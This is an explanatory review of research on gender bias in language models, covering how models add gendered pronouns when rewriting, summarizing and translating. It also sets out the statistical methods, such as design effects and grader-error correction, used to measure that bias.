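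To show how this can distort a measurement, they wrote simple summarizers and scored how far the balance of male and female words in the summaries was from an even split. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, a program that picked three sentences at random scored 0.15, although it had no way of favouring men. A program designed to be sexist, which chose the sentences with the most male words from sports articles and the most female words from family articles, scored only 0.02.

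The measure worked better when it compared the summaries with the articles' own gender split instead of an even one. The random program's score fell to 0.02 and the sexist program's rose to 0.10. But a third program, which ignored gender and took more sentences from sports articles than from family articles, scored 0.14. Adjusting for the overall share of men isn't enough when gender and topic are correlated.

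Steen and Markert therefore made their own inputs. They took 683 newswire articles and replaced the first names, pronouns and titles, leaving almost everything else alone. With 20 versions of each article, this gave 13,660 inputs. In one set, half the people in each article were men and half were women. In a second set, everyone in an article had the same gender. They then used three main measures:

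- **Inclusion bias** compares the odds that a summary mentions a man from the article with the odds for a woman. If the probabilities are *p* and *q*, with *p* the larger, the score is [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)] − 1. Equal treatment gives 0.
- **Hallucination bias** concerns people who appear in the summary but not in the article. It is the distance between the male share of these people and one half, so the maximum is 0.5.
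- **Distinguishability** measures whether a program can tell if the article was about men or women after names and gendered pronouns have gone from the summary. The score is twice the program's accuracy minus 1, so guessing gives 0.

They tested seven summarizers: two versions each of BART and Pegasus, which are older models trained for summarization, and three sizes of Llama 2, a chat model from 2023. Inclusion bias was between 0.00 and 0.04, which is very low. To check that the measure could detect bias, they told the middle-sized Llama 2 to focus on women, and its score rose from 0.04 to 0.71.

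Hallucination bias was much higher, between 0.31 and 0.44, which means that men made up 81% to 94% of the added people whose gender the researchers could determine. Many were real politicians of the period, such as Mikhail Gorbachev. Distinguishability reached 0.24 for BART trained on XSum, which corresponds to an accuracy of 62%. That model wrote "first woman" or "first female" 23 times and "first man" once.

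None of these scores is a gendering rate, because the articles already gave most people's gender through pronouns and titles, and a politician whom the summarizer adds is not a person from the input. But the design would suit a study of gendering if the researchers removed the pronouns and titles and changed only the name. *HALF* (2025), a later set of fairness tests, reuses the corpus with just one male and one female version of each article. This takes less computation but makes it harder to separate the effect of gender from the effect of the particular names.

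### Confidence intervals for repeated texts

Steen and Markert calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing new samples from their own data and measuring how much the score varied. For Pegasus trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, hallucination bias was 0.38. Twenty versions of one article are not independent evidence, so the 95% interval was much wider when they resampled the articles (0.14 to 0.50) than when they resampled the versions of each article (0.35 to 0.40). The result depended far more on which articles were in the study than on which names they contained.

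The same problem arises with several rewrites of one note. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a formula from survey research for the factor by which repetition increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of outputs per text, and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same text. Suppose a model rewrites 100 notes five times each, the gendering rate is 30%, and ρ is 0.5. Treating the 500 rewrites as independent gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The design effect is 3, so the correct margin is about 7 points. Averaging the outputs for each note and analyzing the 100 averages accounts for this correlation without a separate estimate of ρ.

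Miller found that standard errors on one reading test, which had many questions about each passage, tripled after adjusting for the grouping of questions by passage. Notes can also be grouped by occupation, so a study with thousands of notes about ten occupations has good evidence about those ten but little about occupations in general. The usual formulas for grouped data also become unreliable with few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as a standard minimum.

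Researchers can compare two models more precisely if both rewrite the same notes, by taking the difference in scores for each note and averaging those differences. The models tend to add pronouns to the same notes, so much of the variation between notes cancels out. By Miller's formula, if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the scores halves the variance of the difference.

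### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

More data won't remove errors that the grader makes consistently. An automatic grader can miss an added pronoun, or it can report one where there is none, perhaps because the pronoun belongs to another person. Its sensitivity is the share of gendered rewrites that it catches, and its specificity is the share of the other rewrites that it correctly clears. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the two determine the rate that researchers will observe on average:

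observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The table shows invented results for 1,000 rewrites and a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| True rate | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 13.5% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 31% |
| 60% | 480 | 40 | 52% |

This grader's misses and false alarms almost cancel out when the true rate is 30%, but at 5% most of the rewrites it flags are false alarms. If a developer reduced gendering from 30% to 5%, the measured rate would fall from 31% to 13.5%, making the improvement look much smaller than it was.

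Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first row, this is (0.135 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.7, or 5%.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Suppose that people label 100 gendered rewrites and 100 others, and find the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would then run from 0% to about 12% for the first row. Almost nine-tenths of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, so when gendering is rare, it makes sense to have people label mostly rewrites that did not add a gender.

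Researchers can make this correction while also allowing for repeated texts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used a classifier to find pairs of similar items from different reviewers. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the 82 papers, drew new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and applied the correction again. The same procedure would work with notes in place of papers.

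The correction can make a comparison worse if the grader's accuracy differs between models. Suppose two models both have a true gendering rate of 20%, and the grader's sensitivity is 80% for both. Its specificity is 95% for the first model but 85% for the second, whose rewrites mention more people. The observed rates are 20% and 28%. If the researchers measured the grader's accuracy only on the first model and used those figures for both, the corrected rates would be 20% and 31%, so the correction would widen the false gap from 8 percentage points to 11.

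Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious case with real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and other models graded the answers. With Mistral Large as the grader, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A value of 0 means the grader's verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers were correct. Applying one model's correction to both could put the wrong model ahead, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the correct ranking.

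Pronoun graders could have the same problem. The grader that Kotek and colleagues used was worst at identifying outputs with no pronoun for the main person, so its accuracy may well differ between a model that avoids pronouns and one that uses them freely. A study that compares such models needs a human-labelled sample of each model's outputs.

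## What experiments on rewriting have found

Two experiments on rewriting seem to contradict each other. In *ProText*, models often added *he* or *she* to texts that left a person's gender open. In a study of role nouns such as *fireman*, models mostly replaced gendered words with neutral ones. Both experiments included GPT-4o, so differences between the models can't fully explain this. The experiments also used different texts and tasks.

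### The *ProText* texts

Kotek and colleagues varied three things: the kind of word that introduces the main person, the gender that people associate with that word, and the pronoun that follows. Of the 640 texts, 200 introduce the person by name, 180 by occupation, 130 by title and 130 by a kinship term. Titles and kinship terms have smaller shares because English has few of them. The writers could choose from only nine titles, including *Sir*, *Mx.* and *Rev.*

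The table shows how many texts with names and occupations use each pronoun.

| Noun and its usual association | *he* | *she* | *they* | No pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, male | 15 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Name, female | 0 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Name, ambiguous | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Occupation, male | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Occupation, female | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Occupation, ambiguous | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

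The researchers left out pronouns that don't match a name, title or kinship term, such as *he* for somebody named Emma, because the writers found these combinations confusing and often produced inconsistent texts. For occupations, the researchers asked for more mismatches, such as a firefighter called *she*, than matches, because they expected mismatches to cause more errors.

The names came from US Social Security data and online lists of popular baby names. The occupations came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and a published study in which people rated jobs by gender. Some of the categories are debatable. The male list includes *lawyer* and *doctor*, while the neutral list includes *attorney* and *pediatrician*. A model that adds *he* is therefore counted as following a stereotype if the text says *lawyer*, but as defaulting to *he* if it says *attorney*.

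The researchers encouraged the writers to use one to three features of informal writing, such as slang, sarcasm, emojis or run-on sentences. The texts average 66 words.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote every text twice, once with the instruction "Transform this passage into a journalistic writing style" and once with "Rewrite the text to make it more humorous". The researchers expected both instructions to produce harmless outputs of roughly the original length. They chose the journalistic style because it encourages reported speech and descriptions of people, where pronouns can appear. The 640 texts gave 2,560 rewrites.

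### Pronouns the models kept and added

When the input used *he* or *she* for the main person, the models rarely changed it. The misgendering rate was below 5% whether the noun had a male, a female or no clear association. But only 40 of the 180 texts about a name or an occupation that use *he* or *she* have a pronoun that goes against the stereotype. A model could do well on the other 140 by guessing from the noun or by having no strong expectation. Despite the low average, the rate could be higher for texts that go against the stereotype, such as those about female roofers or male nurses.

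When the input used *they* or no pronoun, both models often added a gender. Kotek and colleagues call this "common" but give the exact rates only in bar charts. The journalistic and humorous versions produced similar patterns. The humorous instruction didn't require a change from *I* to the third person, so that change can't account for all the added pronouns.

When a noun was strongly associated with one gender, the pronouns that the models added very consistently matched that gender. The paper describes the added pronouns as "exclusively" following stereotypes, which would mean a stereotype alignment of 100%. Kotek writes, less strongly, that texts about a nurse "tended to get *she*" and texts about a doctor tended to get *he*. For ambiguous nouns such as *artist*, the models added *he* more often than *she*.

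Errors were also slightly more common for nouns associated with women than for those associated with men. This is compatible with a default to *he*, because a model can add *she* to texts about nurses slightly more often than it adds *he* to texts about roofers, and still add *he* more often than *she* to texts about artists.

The rate was highest for titles and kinship terms and lowest for occupations. The high rate for titles and kinship terms may be partly because *ProText* counts *she* as added even after *Mrs.*, but that rule doesn't affect the comparison between names and occupations. The mix of texts can't explain why the rate was higher for names than for occupations either. Among texts with *they* or no pronoun, 60 of the 110 name texts used ambiguous names, while 30 of the 90 occupation texts used ambiguous occupations. Models added gender less often to ambiguous nouns, so this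 mix should have lowered the rate for names.

The gap between names and occupations may just reflect how strongly each is associated with gender, since *Emma* indicates a woman more reliably than *florist* does. Kotek and colleagues suspect that developers have also trained models to be careful about occupations in particular, because older bias tests include so many of them.

Small differences in these results may be due to chance because the groups are small. Only 30 texts mention an occupation associated with women and use *they* or no pronoun. If a model added a gender to half of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. Including the results from the second instruction reduces this margin less than 30 new texts would, because the model is rewriting the same texts. The broad pattern is much more reliable than any ranking of, for example, male against female nouns.

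### Narrators, partners and plurals

The main rates cover only the person the writer had to mention. While reading the outputs, Kotek and colleagues found other problems in a further 2.2% of the 2,560 rewrites, or about 56. These included the assumptions about couples, the gendered nouns and the cases of degendering described earlier. Models also gave a gender to narrators who had not mentioned one.

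The hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation is one of these narrators. In the original note, the warden is a woman ("she gave me a warning") and the hunter is only *I*. The researchers were probably testing the warden's gender, since *warden* is on their list of male occupations. A rewrite that kept the warden female would then pass the main test even though it made the narrator a man. The main rate therefore understates how many rewrites add a gender to somebody.

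Another narrator had been to a barber, and GPT-4o's news version referred to "the client, who recently had both his hair and beard trimmed". Most people who have a beard trimmed are men, so this guess was more likely to be right than the one about the hunter.

Models did not always add a gendered pronoun. When a customer who wanted to change an order wrote "This is a gift for my husband", Gemini rewrote it as a gift for "their husband". Gemini also wrote "the kid itself" about a baby named Kai, which the *ProText* rules allow. English speakers sometimes call a baby *it*, though calling an adult *it* would be insulting.

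Some rewrites avoided gender but changed the number of people. One writer complained, "They are not the best journalist to be fair". Gemini's humorous version mocked "these 'journalists'", although the singular noun in the original showed that the writer meant one person. Counting gendered pronouns would not detect this change.

Unlike the main results, these cases are observations that the study wasn't designed to collect. They show that the errors occur, but 2.2% isn't a reliable estimate of how often models assign narrators a gender. A proper estimate would divide the number of gendered narrators by the number of texts that don't state the narrator's gender. It would also treat the journalistic rewrites separately because they usually replace *I*.

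### How far to trust the pronoun labels

Kotek and colleagues also compared their automatic grader's labels with human labels. Precision is the share of the grader's labels for a category that are correct. Recall is the share of cases in that category that the grader labels correctly. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

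| Label | Count | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 516 | 43% | 73% | 0.54 |
| Masculine | 598 | 78% | 71% | 0.74 |
| Neutral | 755 | 89% | 67% | 0.76 |
| Feminine | 684 | 91% | 73% | 0.81 |
| Overall | 2,553 | 78% | 71% | 0.71 |

The counts add up to 2,553, seven fewer than the number of rewrites, so the comparison covered nearly all of them. It isn't clear whether these are counts of the pronouns people found in the outputs or of the pronoun categories assigned to the inputs, which matters a great deal for the row with the worst score.

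The grader correctly identified 73% of the 516 cases that the human labels marked "none", or about 377. Its precision on that label was 43%, so it must have used the label about 876 times. This means the grader labelled roughly 500 rewrites "none" when the human label named a pronoun. If people labelled the outputs, the grader missed a pronoun in about a fifth of all rewrites, and anyone who relied on it alone could badly underestimate gendering.

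If the labels instead describe the inputs, many of these 500 cases aren't mistakes. For example, if a note calls a florist *she* and the news version says only "the florist", the grader would correctly report no pronoun, but its answer wouldn't match the note's label. The table would then mix the grader's errors with changes the models made.

The researchers attribute the low score to writers who were supposed to use no pronoun for the main person but often introduced a second person, who could have one. Yet a grader that confused the two people should mainly report a pronoun for somebody who has none. That would lower recall for "none", but recall for "none" is as high as for any other label, and only its precision is low.

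The published results don't depend on the grader alone, because the researchers checked its labels by hand. They recommend that other users of the dataset do the same, especially for texts without pronouns.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) had models write narratives about people whose gender the prompt did not give. A separate language model, Flan-T5, then labelled the gender in each narrative as male, female or none. The paper also tested Flan-T5 on 9,600 narratives for which the researchers had specified a gender. Its label matched the specified gender in 90.5% of them, was "none" in 4.0% and was the other gender in 5.5%.

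That is a good result, but every narrative in the check had a specified gender, so the check can't measure how often Flan-T5 assigns a gender to a neutral text. That error would inflate a gendering rate. The researchers had a good reason not to count pronouns instead, because 15.9% of these narratives were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns. Counting pronouns would pose the same problem in a rewriting study that includes first-person narrators.

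### What models do with *fireman* and *firewoman*

Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs’ revisions*, studied nouns rather than pronouns. They started with 527 sentences from personal "About Me" web pages, each with a role noun such as *chairperson* or *outdoorsman*. They removed sentences with names or other gendered words, so that the role noun would be the only likely sign of the writer's gender. They then made three versions of each sentence, using one of 50 sets of nouns such as *firefighter*, *fireman* and *firewoman*.

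Before each sentence, the researchers introduced the person writing the page. Some introductions only used a pronoun ("My friend is writing her 'About Me' page"). Others stated the friend's pronouns ("who uses she/her pronouns") or gender ("who is a woman"). With equivalents for men and for *they* or nonbinary people, there were nine introductions. Combining these with 527 sentences and three nouns gave 14,229 prompts, which the researchers sent to GPT-4o and three smaller open models released in 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Nemo.

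All four models changed gendered nouns more often than neutral ones. They usually chose the neutral member of the set, such as *firefighter*, or an alternative such as *outdoor enthusiast*, and 95.7% of the alternatives were gender-neutral. A model that just reproduced common usage from its training data should have moved in the opposite direction, because the original web pages used more gendered than neutral role nouns.

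The introduction made a large difference. Watson and colleagues used a logistic regression to model the odds that a noun would be changed, meaning the probability that it is changed divided by the probability that it isn't. For GPT-4o and *fireman*, replacing *his* with *her* in the introduction multiplies the estimated odds by about 46. This factor is *e* to the power 3.82, because the sum of the coefficients rises by 3.82, from 0.41 to 0.25 + 3.98 = 4.23.

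The table gives the factors for the same sentence when only the introduction changes.

| Change in the introduction | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *his* to *her*, sentence with *fireman* | 46 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| *his* to *their*, sentence with *fireman* | 23 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| pronoun used to pronoun declared, any noun | 11 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| pronoun used to gender declared, any noun | 17 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

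A factor of 46 multiplies the odds of a change, not its probability. If GPT-4o had a 2% chance of replacing *fireman* for a friend referred to as *he*, the chance would rise to about 48% for a friend referred to as *she*. The factors also depend on how often a model revises anything, so they don't show which models are more inclusive. But the effect was in the same direction for every model.

The models' replacement wording also depended on the person. The models almost always replaced a gendered noun with neutral wording for a friend described with *they* or as nonbinary. They sometimes chose *firefighter* and sometimes *firewoman* for a woman described as a *fireman*. Watson and colleagues conclude that the models treated neutral nouns as required for nonbinary people but optional for women and men.

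Declaring a person's pronouns or gender mostly led to more neutral nouns. In one published example, a model kept *fireman* when the introduction only used a friend's pronoun, but changed it to *firefighter* when the introduction declared that pronoun. However, such declarations also produced more gendered nouns. A user who writes "my friend is a woman" may get *chairperson* when they want *chairwoman*, or the reverse.

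Not all of these changes are improvements. A woman may have deliberately chosen *spokeswoman* for her own page, and changing it to *spokesperson* is degendering. Feminist language reform favours neutral job titles for everybody, whereas trans-inclusive reform also respects a gendered term that the person has chosen. A model can't follow both when they conflict, and a single sentence often doesn't show which one the writer would prefer.

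### The effect of the surrounding sentence

Watson and colleagues also tested whether a sentence about a stereotypically male subject would affect the choice of noun. They took the neutral version of each sentence, added "I am a woman", "I am a man" or "I am a person", and had a version of Llama 3.1 8B compute the probability of each ending. Their measure of how feminine a context is was:

p(woman) / [p(woman) + p(man)]

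If the probabilities of *woman* and *man* were 2% and 6%, the score would be 0.25, which indicates a masculine context. The calculation uses the neutral noun, so a sentence doesn't score as masculine just because it originally contained *fireman*.

The models were more likely to replace feminine nouns such as *sportswoman* when the context was masculine, but a feminine context did not make them more likely to replace masculine nouns such as *sportsman*. The researchers suggest that the models may treat masculine nouns as suitable for anyone because writers used them that way for so long. This resembles the preference for *he* with ambiguous nouns in *ProText*, although that result concerns words a model adds rather than words it removes.

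The models' explanations for their changes were also inconsistent. When a model replaced a gendered noun with an alternative wording, 29% of the explanations used words related to inclusiveness, compared with 6% when it replaced a neutral noun. Explanations for replacing neutral nouns more often mentioned sounding natural (8%, compared with 4% for gendered nouns). For example, a model might say it removed *outdoorsman* to be inclusive, but removed *outdoorsperson* because it sounded awkward.

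The person's gender also affected the explanations that models generated for their changes. When models replaced a gendered noun with a neutral one, words about inclusiveness appeared in 58% of the explanations for nonbinary people and 43% of those for women and men. Words about professionalism appeared in 4% of the explanations for nonbinary people and 19% of those for women and men. These explanations affect what users learn about neutral language, but they are weak evidence of how a model arrived at its choice, because it generates them in the same way as the rest of its output.

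### Neutral nouns and gendered pronouns

The two experiments are compatible because they counted different words. Suppose a model changes "the fireman will visit on Tuesday" to "the firefighter said he will visit on Tuesday". Watson and colleagues would record a change to neutral language, while the *ProText* grader would record a masculine pronoun. A company that checked only job titles could believe that its assistant writes neutrally even though it adds gendered pronouns.

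The inputs also differed. "About Me" sentences are in the first person, so a model can revise one without using any third-person pronoun. It can also make a gendered noun neutral by replacing one word. A *ProText* note often needs new sentences in another style, and a model that writes several sentences about a nurse has to choose how to refer to the nurse each time.

Nearly all the *ProText* results about added gender come from texts that didn't indicate the main person's gender. In the role-noun study, seven of the nine introductions stated the friend's gender or gave *he* or *she* as the friend's pronoun. If a model changed *chairperson* to *chairwoman* after reading "my friend who is a woman", it hadn't invented her gender. The introduction with *their* is closest to the *ProText* texts. With that introduction, the models overwhelmingly switched to neutral nouns, but nobody tested whether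 the models would have kept *they* in a news story about the same friend.

The introductions may also have made gender more prominent. A user who says that a friend uses *they/them* pronouns has raised the topic, and declared pronouns did lead to more neutral nouns. The *ProText* instructions specified a style and did not mention gender. That is closer to what people usually ask an assistant to do, so the *ProText* results are a better guide to what happens when the user isn't thinking about pronouns.

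Even with nouns, models don't always move towards neutral wording. In one *ProText* rewrite, GPT-4o changed "salesperson" to "salesman". This single case shouldn't outweigh the general pattern Watson and colleagues found across thousands of prompts, but it shows that a model which usually prefers neutral job titles can still replace one with a gendered title when it writes a different kind of text.

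### Would other models do the same?

According to Kotek, reviewers of *ProText* first asked why it did not include more models and prompts. Kotek agrees that the team should run more but is "confident that the results are not going to be any different", only more numerous. The role-noun study gives this some support, because four models from four companies responded to gender in similar ways, though the size of the effects varied widely. Testing more models might therefore confirm the direction of the *ProText* results but produce very different rates.

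Testing more prompts could matter even more than testing more models. In *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models choose a pronoun, then added a little context that should have made no difference. The models' choices changed substantially. The link between those choices and gender stereotypes weakened or disappeared, and irrelevant details, such as the gender of a pronoun that referred to someone else, began to affect which pronoun the models chose.

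This seems to conflict with *ProText*, where the notes are full of context and the added pronouns still followed stereotypes, possibly because the context in a real note usually fits the occupation. A note about a nurse may mention a ward or a patient, which reinforces the association, whereas Kumar and colleagues chose context that carried no information. Their result makes it more plausible that another person's pronoun, such as *her* for a grandma, influenced some of the *ProText* rewrites. Running the same notes with that pronoun changed from feminine to masculine would test this.

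Some doctors use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians reported correcting wrong pronouns, misspelled names and statements attributed to the wrong speaker. A patient and a doctor mostly call each other *you*, so a recording may contain no pronoun that shows the patient's gender, but the note needs to refer to the patient in the third person. The interviews don't establish how often the errors occurred, or whether the wrong pronouns came from the software guessing a gender or picking up a pronoun meant for a relative.

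Newer models may also avoid gender more often. The University of Washington (2026) reported on 23,800 stories about animals by six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The character was gender-neutral or had no gender in 57% of the stories, male in 41% and female in 2%. Melanie Walsh, the senior author, suspects that companies use neutral language to avoid bias when the gender is unclear.

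If a character did have a gender, it was male about 95% of the time. A model that assigns gender less often can therefore still default very strongly to *he*. The experiment involved new stories, though, and a bear can be called *it*, unlike a social worker. It is therefore better evidence that gendering rates differ by task than of what GPT-5.1 would do with the social worker's note. Neither *ProText* nor the role-noun study included a model released in 2026, so their rates describe models now several generations old.

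## Occupations, topics and the default to he

A model that calls a roofer *he* may be following the stereotype of the job, or it may choose *he* for anybody whose gender is unknown. Texts about roofers can't separate these two patterns because both lead to *he*, but in texts about nurses the stereotype leads to *she* and the default to *he*. *ProText* found both patterns, with models using mostly *she* for nurses but more *he* than *she* for artists, whose job has no strong gender association.

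Some other experiments only asked models which of two people an existing *he* or *she* referred to. The results can show which jobs a model associates with women, but not whether it defaults to *he*, because the input already contains the pronoun. In others, the model supplied the gender itself while translating, guessing who wrote a text or writing a story.

### Attaching a pronoun to one of two people

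Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, wrote 15 sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift". Each sentence paired a job people associate with men and one they associate with women, and the pronoun could grammatically refer to either person. Swapping the jobs and changing the pronoun gave 60 versions. The researchers gave each version to four models from 2023 three times and asked who was late.

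The swaps rule out several explanations that don't involve gender. A model that always chose the person mentioned first, or always chose the nurse because a doctor is more likely to complain about a nurse's lateness than the reverse, would give the same answers for *he* and *she*. But the models were 6.8 times more likely to choose a stereotypically female job when the pronoun was *she*, and 3.4 times more likely to choose a stereotypically male one when it was *he*.

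Only 5% of the answers mentioned that the sentence was ambiguous, but three of the four models mostly acknowledged the ambiguity when the researchers asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person. When the sentence included names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", the models matched the pronoun to the name rather than the stereotype at least 97% of the time.

The models' explanations were less impressive. In a sentence about a teaching assistant who reminded a professor of something, a model interpreted *he* as the professor because that was "the closest noun". When the pronoun was *she*, it chose the teaching assistant and gave the same reason, although the professor was still closer.

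Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications, messages and emails on Apple devices, has a similar problem. In February 2026, the nonprofit AI Forensics published tests of Apple's on-device model, which has about three billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, each scenario in the gender test had two people with different professions and one ambiguous pronoun. A correct summary would have kept the ambiguity. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that across 70,000 scenarios, 77% of the summaries attached the pronoun to one profession, and 67% of those followed gender stereotypes.

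The 67% is a share of the 77%, so it amounts to about 52% of all summaries (0.77 × 0.67). The table compares this with the result for a model that attaches pronouns just as often but picks the person at random.

| Summary | Apple's model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun attached, follows the stereotype | 52% | 38.5% |
| Pronoun attached, goes against the stereotype | 25% | 38.5% |
| Pronoun left open | 23% | 23% |

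Stereotypes therefore add about 13 percentage points to the one half expected by chance, or roughly 9,000 of the 70,000 summaries. This assumes that the scenarios used both pronouns and both orders of the professions equally often. If they didn't, a simple preference for the first person mentioned could move the chance rate away from one half.

The larger problem is that the model attached the pronoun to a particular person at all. A model with no stereotypes that attached pronouns at random would have produced just as many unsupported claims as Apple's, but spread them more evenly between the two professions.

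The 67% covers many professions and includes cases where the model attached *she* to a job associated with women. AppleInsider described it too narrowly, as the share of cases in which the model assumed that the doctor was a man. AppleInsider also quotes AI Forensics' caveat, in its report, that the scenarios are "synthetic constructions" and "not naturalistic notifications". Real messages may rarely contain a pronoun this ambiguous, so 77% is not an estimate of how many notifications on a real phone have the problem.

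AI Forensics also compared Apple's model with Google's smaller Gemma 3 1B, but on 900 scenarios about other social traits instead of on this test. In one scenario, the text didn't say which of two clients had tested positive, and Apple's model said it was the gay client. Apple's model invented an association in 15% of these scenarios and Gemma in 6%. These results don't show whether Gemma is also better with pronouns and professions.

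### When the guesses match the workforce

The Decoder reproduces a chart from the report that plots the model's pronoun choices against the share of women in each US profession. The two match almost perfectly. The model tended to use *she* for nurses and secretaries, and *he* for mechanics and architects. These choices could be read as a realistic reflection of the workforce.

But the summary makes a claim about one person, which a labour statistic about a group can't confirm. Suppose that 90% of nurses and 30% of surgeons are women, and a message about a nurse and a surgeon mentions that "she" was late. If both were equally likely to be late, the probability that *she* means the nurse is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. A model that always chose the nurse would be making the best guess from these statistics, but would be wrong about one such message in four.

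Matching the proportions would cause even more mistakes than always choosing the nurse. A model that chose the nurse at random in 75% of the messages would be wrong in 37.5% of them, because it would sometimes choose the surgeon when the message was about the nurse and sometimes the reverse. A summary that left the pronoun ambiguous would make none of these mistakes. Whoever wrote the message probably knew who was late, but employment figures don't contain that information.

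It's also unclear whether models follow the actual make-up of the workforce or people's beliefs about it. Kotek, Dockum and Sun compared their models' choices with both, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. For *he*, tau was 0.67 with people's ratings of how male or female each job seemed, and 0.50 with US employment figures. For *she*, it was 0.49 and 0.46, a difference too small to mean much with 30 jobs. With *she*, the models also chose stereotypically female jobs more often, and stereotypically male jobs less often, than would be expected from either the ratings or the employment figures. There was no similar effect for *he*.

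AI Forensics' chart doesn't contradict this. People think of nurses as women largely because most nurses are women, so a model that followed people's beliefs would also fit the employment figures well. To separate the two explanations, researchers need jobs where people's beliefs about who does the work differ from the employment figures.

### Translations that add a gender

Translation provides better evidence of a default to *he*, because the model often has to supply a gender that the source lacks. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) used Google Translate on Hungarian sentences about people in various occupations. Hungarian has no separate words for *he* and *she*, so Google Translate had to choose the gender of the English pronoun. The translations were biased against both genders, but much more often against women. The pronouns matched a Hungarian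 survey of which jobs seem masculine or feminine more closely than they matched employment statistics. Adding an adjective affected the pronoun less than changing the occupation did.

Treude and Hata (2023) compared topics within a single occupation, software development. They translated descriptions of development tasks from English into a genderless language and back, 100 times for each task. The first step removes the pronoun's gender, so the system adds the gender of the pronoun in the final English text. That pronoun was *he* every time for testing, but only 6% of the time for requirements elicitation (finding out what a program's users need). It was *he* in 91% of cases for tasks that involved helping others and in 52% for those that involved asking coworkers. Software developers do all of these tasks, so the occupation alone can't explain the differences.

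These percentages are less precise than they look, because repeated translations of one sentence are not independent evidence. *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations* (2024) criticises earlier work for overinterpreting individual pronouns. It repeated the experiment using the translation service DeepL, with 56 tasks and five intermediate languages (Finnish, Indonesian, Estonian, Turkish and Hungarian), and proposed a measure of how much the implied gender varies between repeated translations.

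*Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) separates the two patterns most clearly. In the study, six systems translated 9,805 short English texts into French and Greek. The texts covered all 436 occupations in an international classification and did not indicate the worker's gender. French and Greek usually need a masculine or feminine form, and on average the systems kept the gender open in fewer than 15% of cases.

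The researchers measured bias by comparing the observed probability of a masculine form, *p*, with a reference probability, *r*:

score = (p − r) / r

With *r* set to one half, a score of 0 means that masculine and feminine forms are equally common, and a score of 1 means that every gendered form is masculine. A score of 0.94 therefore means that 97% of gendered forms are masculine. The table shows the French scores converted to percentages this way for occupations that people associate with men, with neither gender, or with women.

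| System | Male association | Neutral | Female association |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, 600 million parameters | 98% | 97% | 53.5% |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion parameters | 89.5% | 83.5% | 40.5% |
| M2M100 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 71% |
| EuroLLM, 1.7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Google Translate | 98% | 97.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 97.5% | 93% | 38.5% |

The neutral column is nearly the same as the male column, which is what a masculine default would produce. If the systems had only followed stereotypes, it would be close to 50%. In the female column, which covers jobs that people associate with women, about half of the gendered forms were masculine, so stereotypes matter as well but only partly overcome the default. The Greek results were similar, with Google Translate reaching 73% masculine forms for these jobs.

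Even with an average near 50%, the systems usually kept to one gender for each occupation. On average, a system used the same gender in more than 80% of the texts for 374 of the 436 occupations, and in every text for 293 of them. Only about 30 occupations had a reasonably even mix. The systems made nurses, midwives and supervisors of cleaning staff feminine, and visual artists, high school teachers, miners and judges masculine. The type of text, such as a short story or a news report, made little difference.

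Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues also compared the translations with employment data for France and Greece from 2011 to 2023. In French, most systems used masculine forms for administrative and specialised secretaries more than 80% of the time, although women held over 90% of these jobs in France in 2023. Neither the workforce nor the stereotype of a secretary explains this, so it is a good example of the masculine default. Overall, most systems used masculine forms nearly twice as often as the employment data would suggest.

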